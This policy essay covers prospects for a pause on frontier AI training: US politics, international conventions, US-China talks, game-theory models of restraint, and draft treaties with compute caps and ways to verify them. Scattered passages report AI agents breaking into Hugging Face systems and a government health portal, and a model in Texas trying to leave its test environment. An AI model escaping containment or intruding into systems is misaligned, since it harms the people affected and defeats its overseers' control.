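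In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. There is no sign that this led to a vote on any of the bills above. In the weeks since the election, lawmakers concerned about AI have put more effort into adding stricter chip export controls to the year-end defence bill. Those controls would not limit training in the United States.

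Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Sanders and Casar had said their bill should be a top priority if the Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

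Even a united party could not pass the bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump then vetoed it, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate:

290 − 259 = 31 House Republicans and 67 − 56 = 11 Senate Republicans

The Democrats are also divided. Many represent states where AI companies employ many people, and the party's leaders have not settled who should write AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint House and Senate committee, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on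 1 December.

Some support comes from outside the Democratic Party's left. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) noted that Sanders attended a September conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. But not everyone concerned about superintelligence supports a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the subject seriously, then called for "a more measured approach".

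A narrower bill therefore has better prospects than a general pause while Trump is president. The Kill Switch Act and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill have sponsors from both parties, and neither would restrict most training. A serious accident could change the outlook quickly, as the Hugging Face break-in did on a smaller scale by prompting the Kill Switch Act. Without such an accident, supporters of a pause may have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029.

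## International agreements in force and the talks between the United States and China

A pause passed by Congress would leave developers in other countries free to train. Extending it abroad would require an international agreement, and none in force limits the size of a training run or lets anyone stop one. The closest to a binding treaty on AI is a European convention that has not taken effect. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have agreed only to talk and to warn each other about incidents.

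### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, after Albania signed. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU among them, but not China (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

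A signature shows support for a treaty, and ratification makes it binding. As of late October, only the EU had ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it counts toward the five but not the three. The convention would then take effect at least three months after these conditions are met. If four member states ratified on 10 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

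Ratifying usually requires a vote in parliament and a check of existing laws, which partly explains the delay. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who suggests that governments also benefit from the delay because they get credit for supporting a binding treaty without yet having to change anything at home. A signatory must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it can end that duty by announcing that it will not join. The United States did this in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

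Even in force, the convention would do little about training. Article 16(4), as printed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, a government might consider banning live face recognition at protests. Each government decides for itself whether a use is incompatible, and it can decide against a ban after assessing the need for one. The clause covers only uses, so a government could comply without discussing a limit on training.

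Article 3 keeps most training out of the convention. It excludes national defence and research and development on systems not yet available for use, and it lets governments exempt work related to national security. The research exclusion does not cover testing done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is broader than the AI Act's exception for tests in real-world conditions. A test in which a model broke into a hospital's patient records might well qualify, because it would violate the patients' privacy.

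The government would then have to address the risk, but it could choose how. A party can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). The US government might argue that the White House accord is enough. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU relies on its AI Act, so the convention adds little to the European Commission's existing powers.

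Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. Enforcement is also weak. The parties would meet periodically to discuss how the convention was working and help settle disputes amicably, but they could not fine a government that ignored it.

### Pledges in Seoul, New York and Paris

The clearest international promise to stop training came from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. DeepSeek, now one of China's best-known developers, did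 not sign.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. Anthropic's later decision to drop its pledge to pause seems inconsistent with the commitments, but they include no penalty, and no official is responsible for checking compliance.

The United Nations has so far concentrated on evidence and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI every year. Their reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the experts can warn that a danger is growing but are not supposed to recommend a pause. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The dialogue, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, produces a summary of what governments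 said.

A panel that cannot give orders may still help bring about a treaty later. Governments created the UN's climate panel in 1988 and agreed their first climate treaty four years later, partly because of the panel's first report. They have found it much harder to agree on binding emissions cuts, even as the science has become clearer.

The UN Security Council could go much further than the General Assembly, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it bind every member state when it finds a threat to international peace. It used this power in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws against helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In principle, it could similarly require states to stop the largest training runs. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, and the Trump administration has spoken against new international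 constraints on AI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council on the risks of advanced AI on 23 September 2026, but a briefing creates no duties.

According to BetaKit, Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain have joined the November 2026 Paris call for AI safety and security, as have ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut down systems when something goes wrong. The US and Chinese governments did not join, nor did Google or Meta.

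Under the shutdown promise, OpenAI would have had to turn off the agents in the Hugging Face break-in once it noticed what they were doing. It could then have fixed the test environment and resumed training the same model, because the promise does not rule out building a more capable system. BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

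Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the industry's own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor and former legal adviser to the State Department, has already worked on an approach to cyberattacks that doesn't require a new treaty. He and other lawyers formed the Oxford Process during the pandemic to publish statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, such as those against health care or elections. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and the group plans to take up AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

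These statements are not legally binding, but judges can cite them, and a government that has endorsed one would find it harder to deny later that the rule exists.

The most promising existing rule for AI is the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. It goes back to a case about a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes drifted over the border and damaged crops in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's future emissions. Canada had agreed to the arbitration in advance, and the tribunal could measure the fumes.

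Under the modern version of the rule, a state must take reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, to keep activities on its territory from causing significant harm elsewhere. A state breaks the rule if it knew, or should have known, about a serious risk and did too little to prevent it, not just because harm occurs.

Governments cannot set their own standard of care. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) both addressed this question in recent advisory opinions on climate change. The tribunal said due diligence is not an obligation that "depends largely on the discretion of a State", according to a Columbia Law School blog post. Factors relevant to the standard include the scientific evidence, international standards and the size of the risk.

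Suppose the half-trained model in Texas escapes and shuts down a hospital in Mexico. Mexico could argue that the US government knew from earlier break-ins that this might happen. The United States would probably reply that no statute let an official stop the run. Under international law, a gap in a country's own law is not normally an excuse, so on this argument Congress would have had to create a power to halt training, or at least some other effective safeguard. The rule is more useful as a reason to pass such a law than as a way to stop a particular run.

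This duty has not yet limited any training, for several reasons. The leading cases concern pollution and other physical damage, and governments disagree about whether the duty also covers harm done through computers. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established a specific rule of this kind for cyberspace. The harm must also be significant. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But a court might not count an intrusion as significant if nobody was hurt and little data was lost. It is also hard to prove that a careful government would have stopped a training run rather than asked for better security, because there are no agreed tests for partly trained models.

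Mexico would also struggle to find a court. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its general acceptance, and China has not given one. When the court has jurisdiction, it can issue interim orders quickly, but it cannot enforce them itself. In March 1999 it ordered the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and Arizona executed him the same day. Two years later the court ruled that the order had been binding.

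### The dialogue and the incident channel

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the most capable models away from non-state groups.

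Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments announced almost the same thing under different names. The White House text refers to the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

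The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the ministry's own statement kept the word "artificial". The disagreement has no practical effect while the two sides are only talking, but under a treaty each side would have to know which systems it had promised to limit.

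The channel is still mostly a plan. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

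If the agents in a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had reached a Chinese site, Washington would probably have called Beijing under Triolo's trigger but might not have under Chan's. Neither trigger would cover the model in Texas, which has only tried to leave its test environment.

Each government also has to learn of an incident before it can notify the other. Triolo said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, only state laws impose those duties, so the reports go to state agencies, and California's law generally doesn't cover a model's escape if nobody is hurt. A federal reporting law would therefore improve the channel more than another summit would.

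Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported, without giving details, that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That claim needs confirmation, because the official Chinese summary, as described in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, mentions an action plan for relations in general, and the White House had not yet published its own account.

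Other reports are more consistent on what Xi and Trump said. Xi wanted closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report. Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, but told the wider summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the two governments held the round of their separate AI dialogue that they had promised for November.

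The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep trying.

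### What China's own rules cover

China regulates AI products more tightly than the United States does, but its main rules are triggered by offering a service rather than by training a model. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer text, images or other generated content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

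Suppose a company in Guizhou trains a model with 4.5 × 10^25 operations and uses it only to help its own engineers. The Interim Measures do not apply, whatever the model can do. If the company turns the model into a public chatbot, it normally has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. It also becomes responsible for its training data, which must come from lawful sources. Under a technical standard, developers should reject a source of text if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful.

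Regulators can order a company that breaks the measures to suspend its service. Like the European Commission's power, this one covers release, and much of it concerns political content. The exemption for models kept from the public resembles the AI Act's exclusion for research. An American laboratory and a Chinese one could each train a dangerous model for internal use without breaking the main AI rules of its own country.

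However, China's government can do more than its formal rules provide for. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history, that of the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. The Communist Party could probably stop a training run with a phone call, while an American president would face the legal difficulties described earlier. If both governments agreed to pause, China might find it easier than the United States to make its companies comply, but harder to convince other countries that they had done so.

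### Would China stop?

Many opponents of a pause argue that China would ignore it and take the lead. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this objection is right.

Suppose each country either pauses or races. Racing while the other pauses gains a lead worth 10 points and costs the other country 10. If both race, neither gains a lead. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would cost each country 100 points. At first, suppose that risk is 5 percent if one country races and 8 percent if both do. A country racing alone then expects 10 − 5 = 5 points, and the country that paused expects −10 − 5 = −15. In each cell the American result comes first:

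| Risk of 5% or 8% | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −15 | −8, −8 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. If China pauses, racing gives the United States 5 instead of 0, and if China races, it gives −8 instead of −15. The same is true for China, so both race and end up with −8, although both would have preferred a joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause would not hold without some way to punish cheating.

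Now suppose the risk is 20 percent if one country races and 25 percent if both do:

| Risk of 20% or 25% | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −30, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −30 | −25, −25 |

If China pauses, the United States now does better by pausing too, since racing alone would cost it 10 points. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. But mutual racing is stable as well: a country that expects the other to race still prefers −25 to −30. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the result depends on what each side expects of the other. The change comes when the expected loss from racing alone outweighs the value of the lead:

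risk × 100 > 10, or a risk above 10 percent

The tables leave out the benefits both countries would lose by waiting for better AI. Including them would raise the level of risk needed to make restraint stable, and so would a more valuable lead. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world might value the lead at 50 points, and restraint would then be stable only if the risk were above 50 percent.

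Countries can also make a pause stable in the first table by watching each other. Suppose a country that cheats has some chance of being caught early, after which the other side starts racing too. A cheat that goes unnoticed earns 5 points, and one that is caught ends up with −8. Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection is high enough:

5 × (1 − chance) − 8 × chance < 0, or a chance above 5 ÷ 13 ≈ 38 percent

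So even leaders who think the risk of catastrophe is fairly low could keep a deal without having to trust each other, if inspections were good enough.

Both tables support the objection to a pause by the United States alone, because it does worse by pausing alone, at −15 rather than −8 in one table and −30 rather than −25 in the other. People who favour pausing alone usually assume instead that most of the danger comes from the leader. If Chinese training carried a risk of only 5 percent while the Americans paused, the United States would do better by pausing alone, at −15, than by joining a race, at −25. That advantage might not last, because if Amodei is right about how close Chinese developers are, their models could within a year be as dangerous as the ones the Americans had declined to build.

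The objection has some historical support. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever known. A pause now would also preserve an American lead that China is trying to close, and Washington tightened its chip export rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted a pause for the same reason it restricts chip exports.

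There is also some evidence that China might cooperate. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, and in Shenzhen he asked for coordination on safety while Trump spoke against global rules. Such statements are easy to make, and China has not offered to limit its own training. But the Communist Party holds back chatbots over political jokes, so it has an obvious interest in avoiding a system that nobody can control. Chinese leaders probably have similar doubts about the United States, since an American president has promised not to slow down and American companies have the best models.

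One expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. That seems plausible, because frontier models, unlike missiles in peacetime, earn money. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, and they agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when satellites let each side count the other's launchers.

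To move from the first table to the second, the two governments must each believe that racing is dangerous even for the winner and know that the other believes it, but they do not need to like each other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the talks is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Even that could help sustain a pause. In the tables, if shared reports of escaped agents convinced both leaders that the risk of racing alone was 20 percent rather than 5, neither would want to break a pause that the other was keeping.

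## Draft treaties that would cap the size of training runs

Governments that distrust each other could keep a joint pause if each could check that the other was complying. A treaty would have to specify what inspectors count, where they may go and what happens after a violation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to do this in the 15 articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, though they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

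### The limits on training

| Compute in one run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Banned |

A developer could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens and stay just under the general ban:

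6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^23 operations

The run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations in the earlier examples would be 45 times the limit of 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also expected better methods to make models trained at the limit more capable every year.

Models trained before the treaty could stay in use, and developers could still adjust them. The medical fine-tuning job that the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid takes 3 × 10^20 operations, so this draft would allow it and would not require a report.

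The post-training limit applies to each run, and the text does not say whether successive runs on one model add up. A developer might try to stay under the limit by proposing five runs of 9 × 10^22 operations instead of one of 4.5 × 10^23. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but negotiators would do better to fix the wording.

The draft would give its Coalition Technical Body, an international agency, a power very close to a clinical hold. The agency could order a pause in any run if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". If the run in Texas were of a permitted size, the agency could stop it and would already have the company's code and data.

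But the agency could not fine or imprison anyone, so each country would have to enforce the order under its own laws. The United States and China could each veto the agency's decisions, so the US government could overrule an order to stop the run in Texas.

### How long the largest unregistered cluster would take

The draft also covers chips, since developers might otherwise train in secret. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

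Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly a cluster of exactly 16 could train. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their peak speed, and that they achieve half of that peak. Each chip then performs about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

At the slower working speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would take five years. A run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations would take 90 years even at the faster speed.

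The post-training limit is easier to break. The same cluster would reach 10^23 operations in 73 days, and someone could start from a capable model whose weights are already public. Limited memory would make this harder, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total and the largest public models take up about 1,000 gigabytes before counting the extra memory that training needs.

A serious violator would therefore want more chips than the draft allows outside registered sites. The times in this table use the same assumptions, and the last column follows Scher and colleagues' judgement:

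| H100s in a secret cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Could inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | With difficulty |

A cluster of about 1,000 chips is the most worrying case. It would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, which almost any government could afford, and it could finish a banned run in under two weeks.

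Someone might also link 60 lawful clusters over the internet. The draft forbids this, but the links would be hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents. It cites the sceptic Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, and it accepts that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. For now, distributed training works on fairly small models, and it needs staff and equipment at many sites, any of which might expose the project.

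### Why the draft restricts research

A fixed limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, a developer could match today's run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations within the draft's limit after about three and a half years:

3^3.5 ≈ 47

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year, at which this would take less than one year.

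The draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose models much more capable, help people train outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. It does not restrict work on specific uses such as drug discovery. Any run above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list. A researcher who found a much better way to train language models could not publish or teach it.

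The restrictions on AI research are the hardest part of the draft to defend. Governments have kept nuclear weapons research secret for decades, but much AI research is already public and needs only a computer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them. Officials might discover a large secret programme this way, but they could easily miss a few people working at home.

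*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors could review the methods used on monitored chips, but not research that stays in a small secret data centre. Inspectors might notice a new method if violators later used it on a large monitored cluster.

Interviews would also be less useful if AI models did the research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, so their draft lets people keep running old models. That judgement is harder to defend now that OpenAI has rated one of its models high on self-improvement. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, warns that a model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. If existing models can do AI research well, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for, even on very small clusters.

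### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that nobody is hiding more. The search for hidden computing would start with an inventory. Each country would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the limit, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The 120-day deadline is optimistic, since Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows two years to find all clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

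Inspectors would compare the register with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to do something similar from public sources. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it identified the buildings that housed only 15 percent of them. Governments could do better because they can demand private records. However, even a register that was 99.9 percent complete would leave out many chips:

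0.1 percent of 20.2 million ≈ 20,000 chips

If all of these chips were in one place, they could finish a banned training run in 14 hours. Some chips also lack accurate records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

New chips are easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the memory those processors need. Inspectors could count chips at a few factories and follow them to registered sites.

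Satellites and power records could also help find hidden chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment that is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable above that size but doubtful below it. A site with 1,000 chips needs about one megawatt, which a small factory might also use. They conclude that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other parts of verification do.

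When evidence points to a particular building, a country could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. A similar rule would not work with two members, but the draft could deny the suspected country a vote.

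Whistleblowers could reveal breaches that satellites cannot detect. The draft would void confidentiality agreements that stopped people from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that whistleblowers and interviews can check many kinds of promises, while technical tools often verify only narrow claims. But whistleblowers may come forward too late, since a secret training run could finish in 12 days. Vladimir Pasechnik told Britain about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected in 1989, more than a decade after it began.

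In the low-risk example in the previous section, a 38 percent chance of early detection was enough to deter cheating. Existing methods would probably give a higher chance than that of detecting 10,000 chips in one place early, but nobody has shown that they would for 1,000 chips.

### Checking what registered chips do

Inspectors at a registered data centre would have to distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. One method is to measure power use, which usually rises and falls regularly during training because thousands of chips repeat the same steps together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this pattern even when the operator tries to disguise training as ordinary use. The method catches most disguised runs within a day, but it is less effective when the operator varies the amount of real work in each step.

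Detecting an illegal run within a day is fast enough if the run lasts months. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit in under three hours and could finish training before anyone raised the alarm. The operator would then have an illegal model, and Barnett notes that other countries could not be sure it had deleted every copy. At the largest sites, inspectors would therefore need to prevent illegal training, not just detect it. They could do this by slowing the connections between chips, because training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

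Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare its jobs and then rerun a sample to check whether the results match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to support such checks. It would record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a fingerprint, and the operator could not substitute other data because its fingerprint would not match.

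| Method | What exists | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Sales records and site visits | Tracing smuggled and resold chips |
| Satellites and power records | Detection of sites above about 10 megawatts | Detection of much smaller sites |
| Power meters | A working detector for disguised training | Faster detection of short runs |
| Data fingerprints | A detailed design | A demonstration device |
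| Controls built into chips | Basic security features | Protection against tampering by governments |

Scher and colleagues expected secure controls inside chips to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

### Leaving the treaty or staying out

A country could leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A government that left to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the draft also provides for the use of force.

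Countries that never joined could not buy AI chips from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression.

The legal basis for an attack is weak. A treaty does not bind a country that has not joined, and the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept a right to act against an imminent attack, but training a model would rarely count as one. An airstrike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war as bad as the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues answer that countries will act on such threats whatever a treaty permits, and that clear rules make misuse less likely. That is a reasonable argument for limiting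 the use of force, but a strike could still start a war.

### A conditional treaty and a joint laboratory

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, in which governments would agree in advance on signs of danger and large training runs would stop only if one appeared. The sign might be a test in which a model copied itself to outside computers, or an auditor's finding that the developer could no longer monitor the model.

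Governments might accept this more readily because they would give up little until the trigger was met. They would still need inspectors and chip registers in place beforehand, since they could hardly find every large cluster in the week after an alarm. They would also argue about whether the alarm was real. One government might have seen the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, and another as a badly sealed test. The greatest weakness is that the dangerous model might already exist by the time the treaty took effect.

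Another design would confine the largest runs to one international laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a secure, safety-focused facility and a ban everywhere else on training above a set level, with 10^24 operations as the suggested limit. As in Scher and colleagues' draft, the limit is based on the size of the run, but the laboratory could exceed it. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a second, lower threshold above which ordinary developers would be regulated. A variant by Bilge would reserve runs above 10^23 operations for the laboratory and cap the laboratory's own runs at 2.5 × 10^25.

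Countries would have a reason to join a shared laboratory if they received some of its benefits. Its members could also slow down without fearing that a rival would overtake them. But a mistake there could be as dangerous as one at a private company, and whoever controlled the laboratory might gain enormous power. The United States and China would have to share their most valuable technology while each tried to keep the other from stealing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" and instead discusses one among the United States and its allies. An allied project would be easier to set up but would leave the race with China in place.

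### Three older treaties

Draft AI treaties borrow heavily from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for instance, draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most useful precedents differ in how members check on each other, whether members have a substitute for what they give up, and why they join.

| Treaty | Checks | Substitute | Main reason to join |
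|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | International inspectors | Alliances, for some countries | Civilian nuclear technology and fewer nuclear-armed neighbours |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None | Other weapons | Fewer enemies with biological weapons |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | National reports and measurements of the air | Other chemicals | Trade, and money for poorer countries |
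| Scher and colleagues' draft | Chip registers, inspectors and intelligence | Existing models and specialised AI | Access to chips and protection from superintelligence |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest model for inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors learned that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared material. Inspectors under an AI treaty would also have to find undeclared sites, and chips would be easier to hide than enrichment plants.

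The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Under the AI draft, the United States and China would accept the same training limits as other members, but they would control the council and could amend the treaty without the others' consent. Countries such as India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would probably object.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. Its members tried for years to add them, but the United States rejected the resulting plan in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies could likewise object to foreign inspectors reading their code. Inspectors would have one advantage under an AI treaty, because a frontier data centre is much easier to tell from an ordinary business than a weapons laboratory is from a vaccine plant.

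The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was the most successful of these treaties, and every country joined. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The proposed embargo on AI chips would work much like those trade restrictions. But AI companies have no substitute for the next frontier model. They could keep selling existing models, though investors who paid for much better ones would lose money.

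Violations of the Montreal Protocol also leave evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, so verifying an AI treaty would depend far more on access to data centers.

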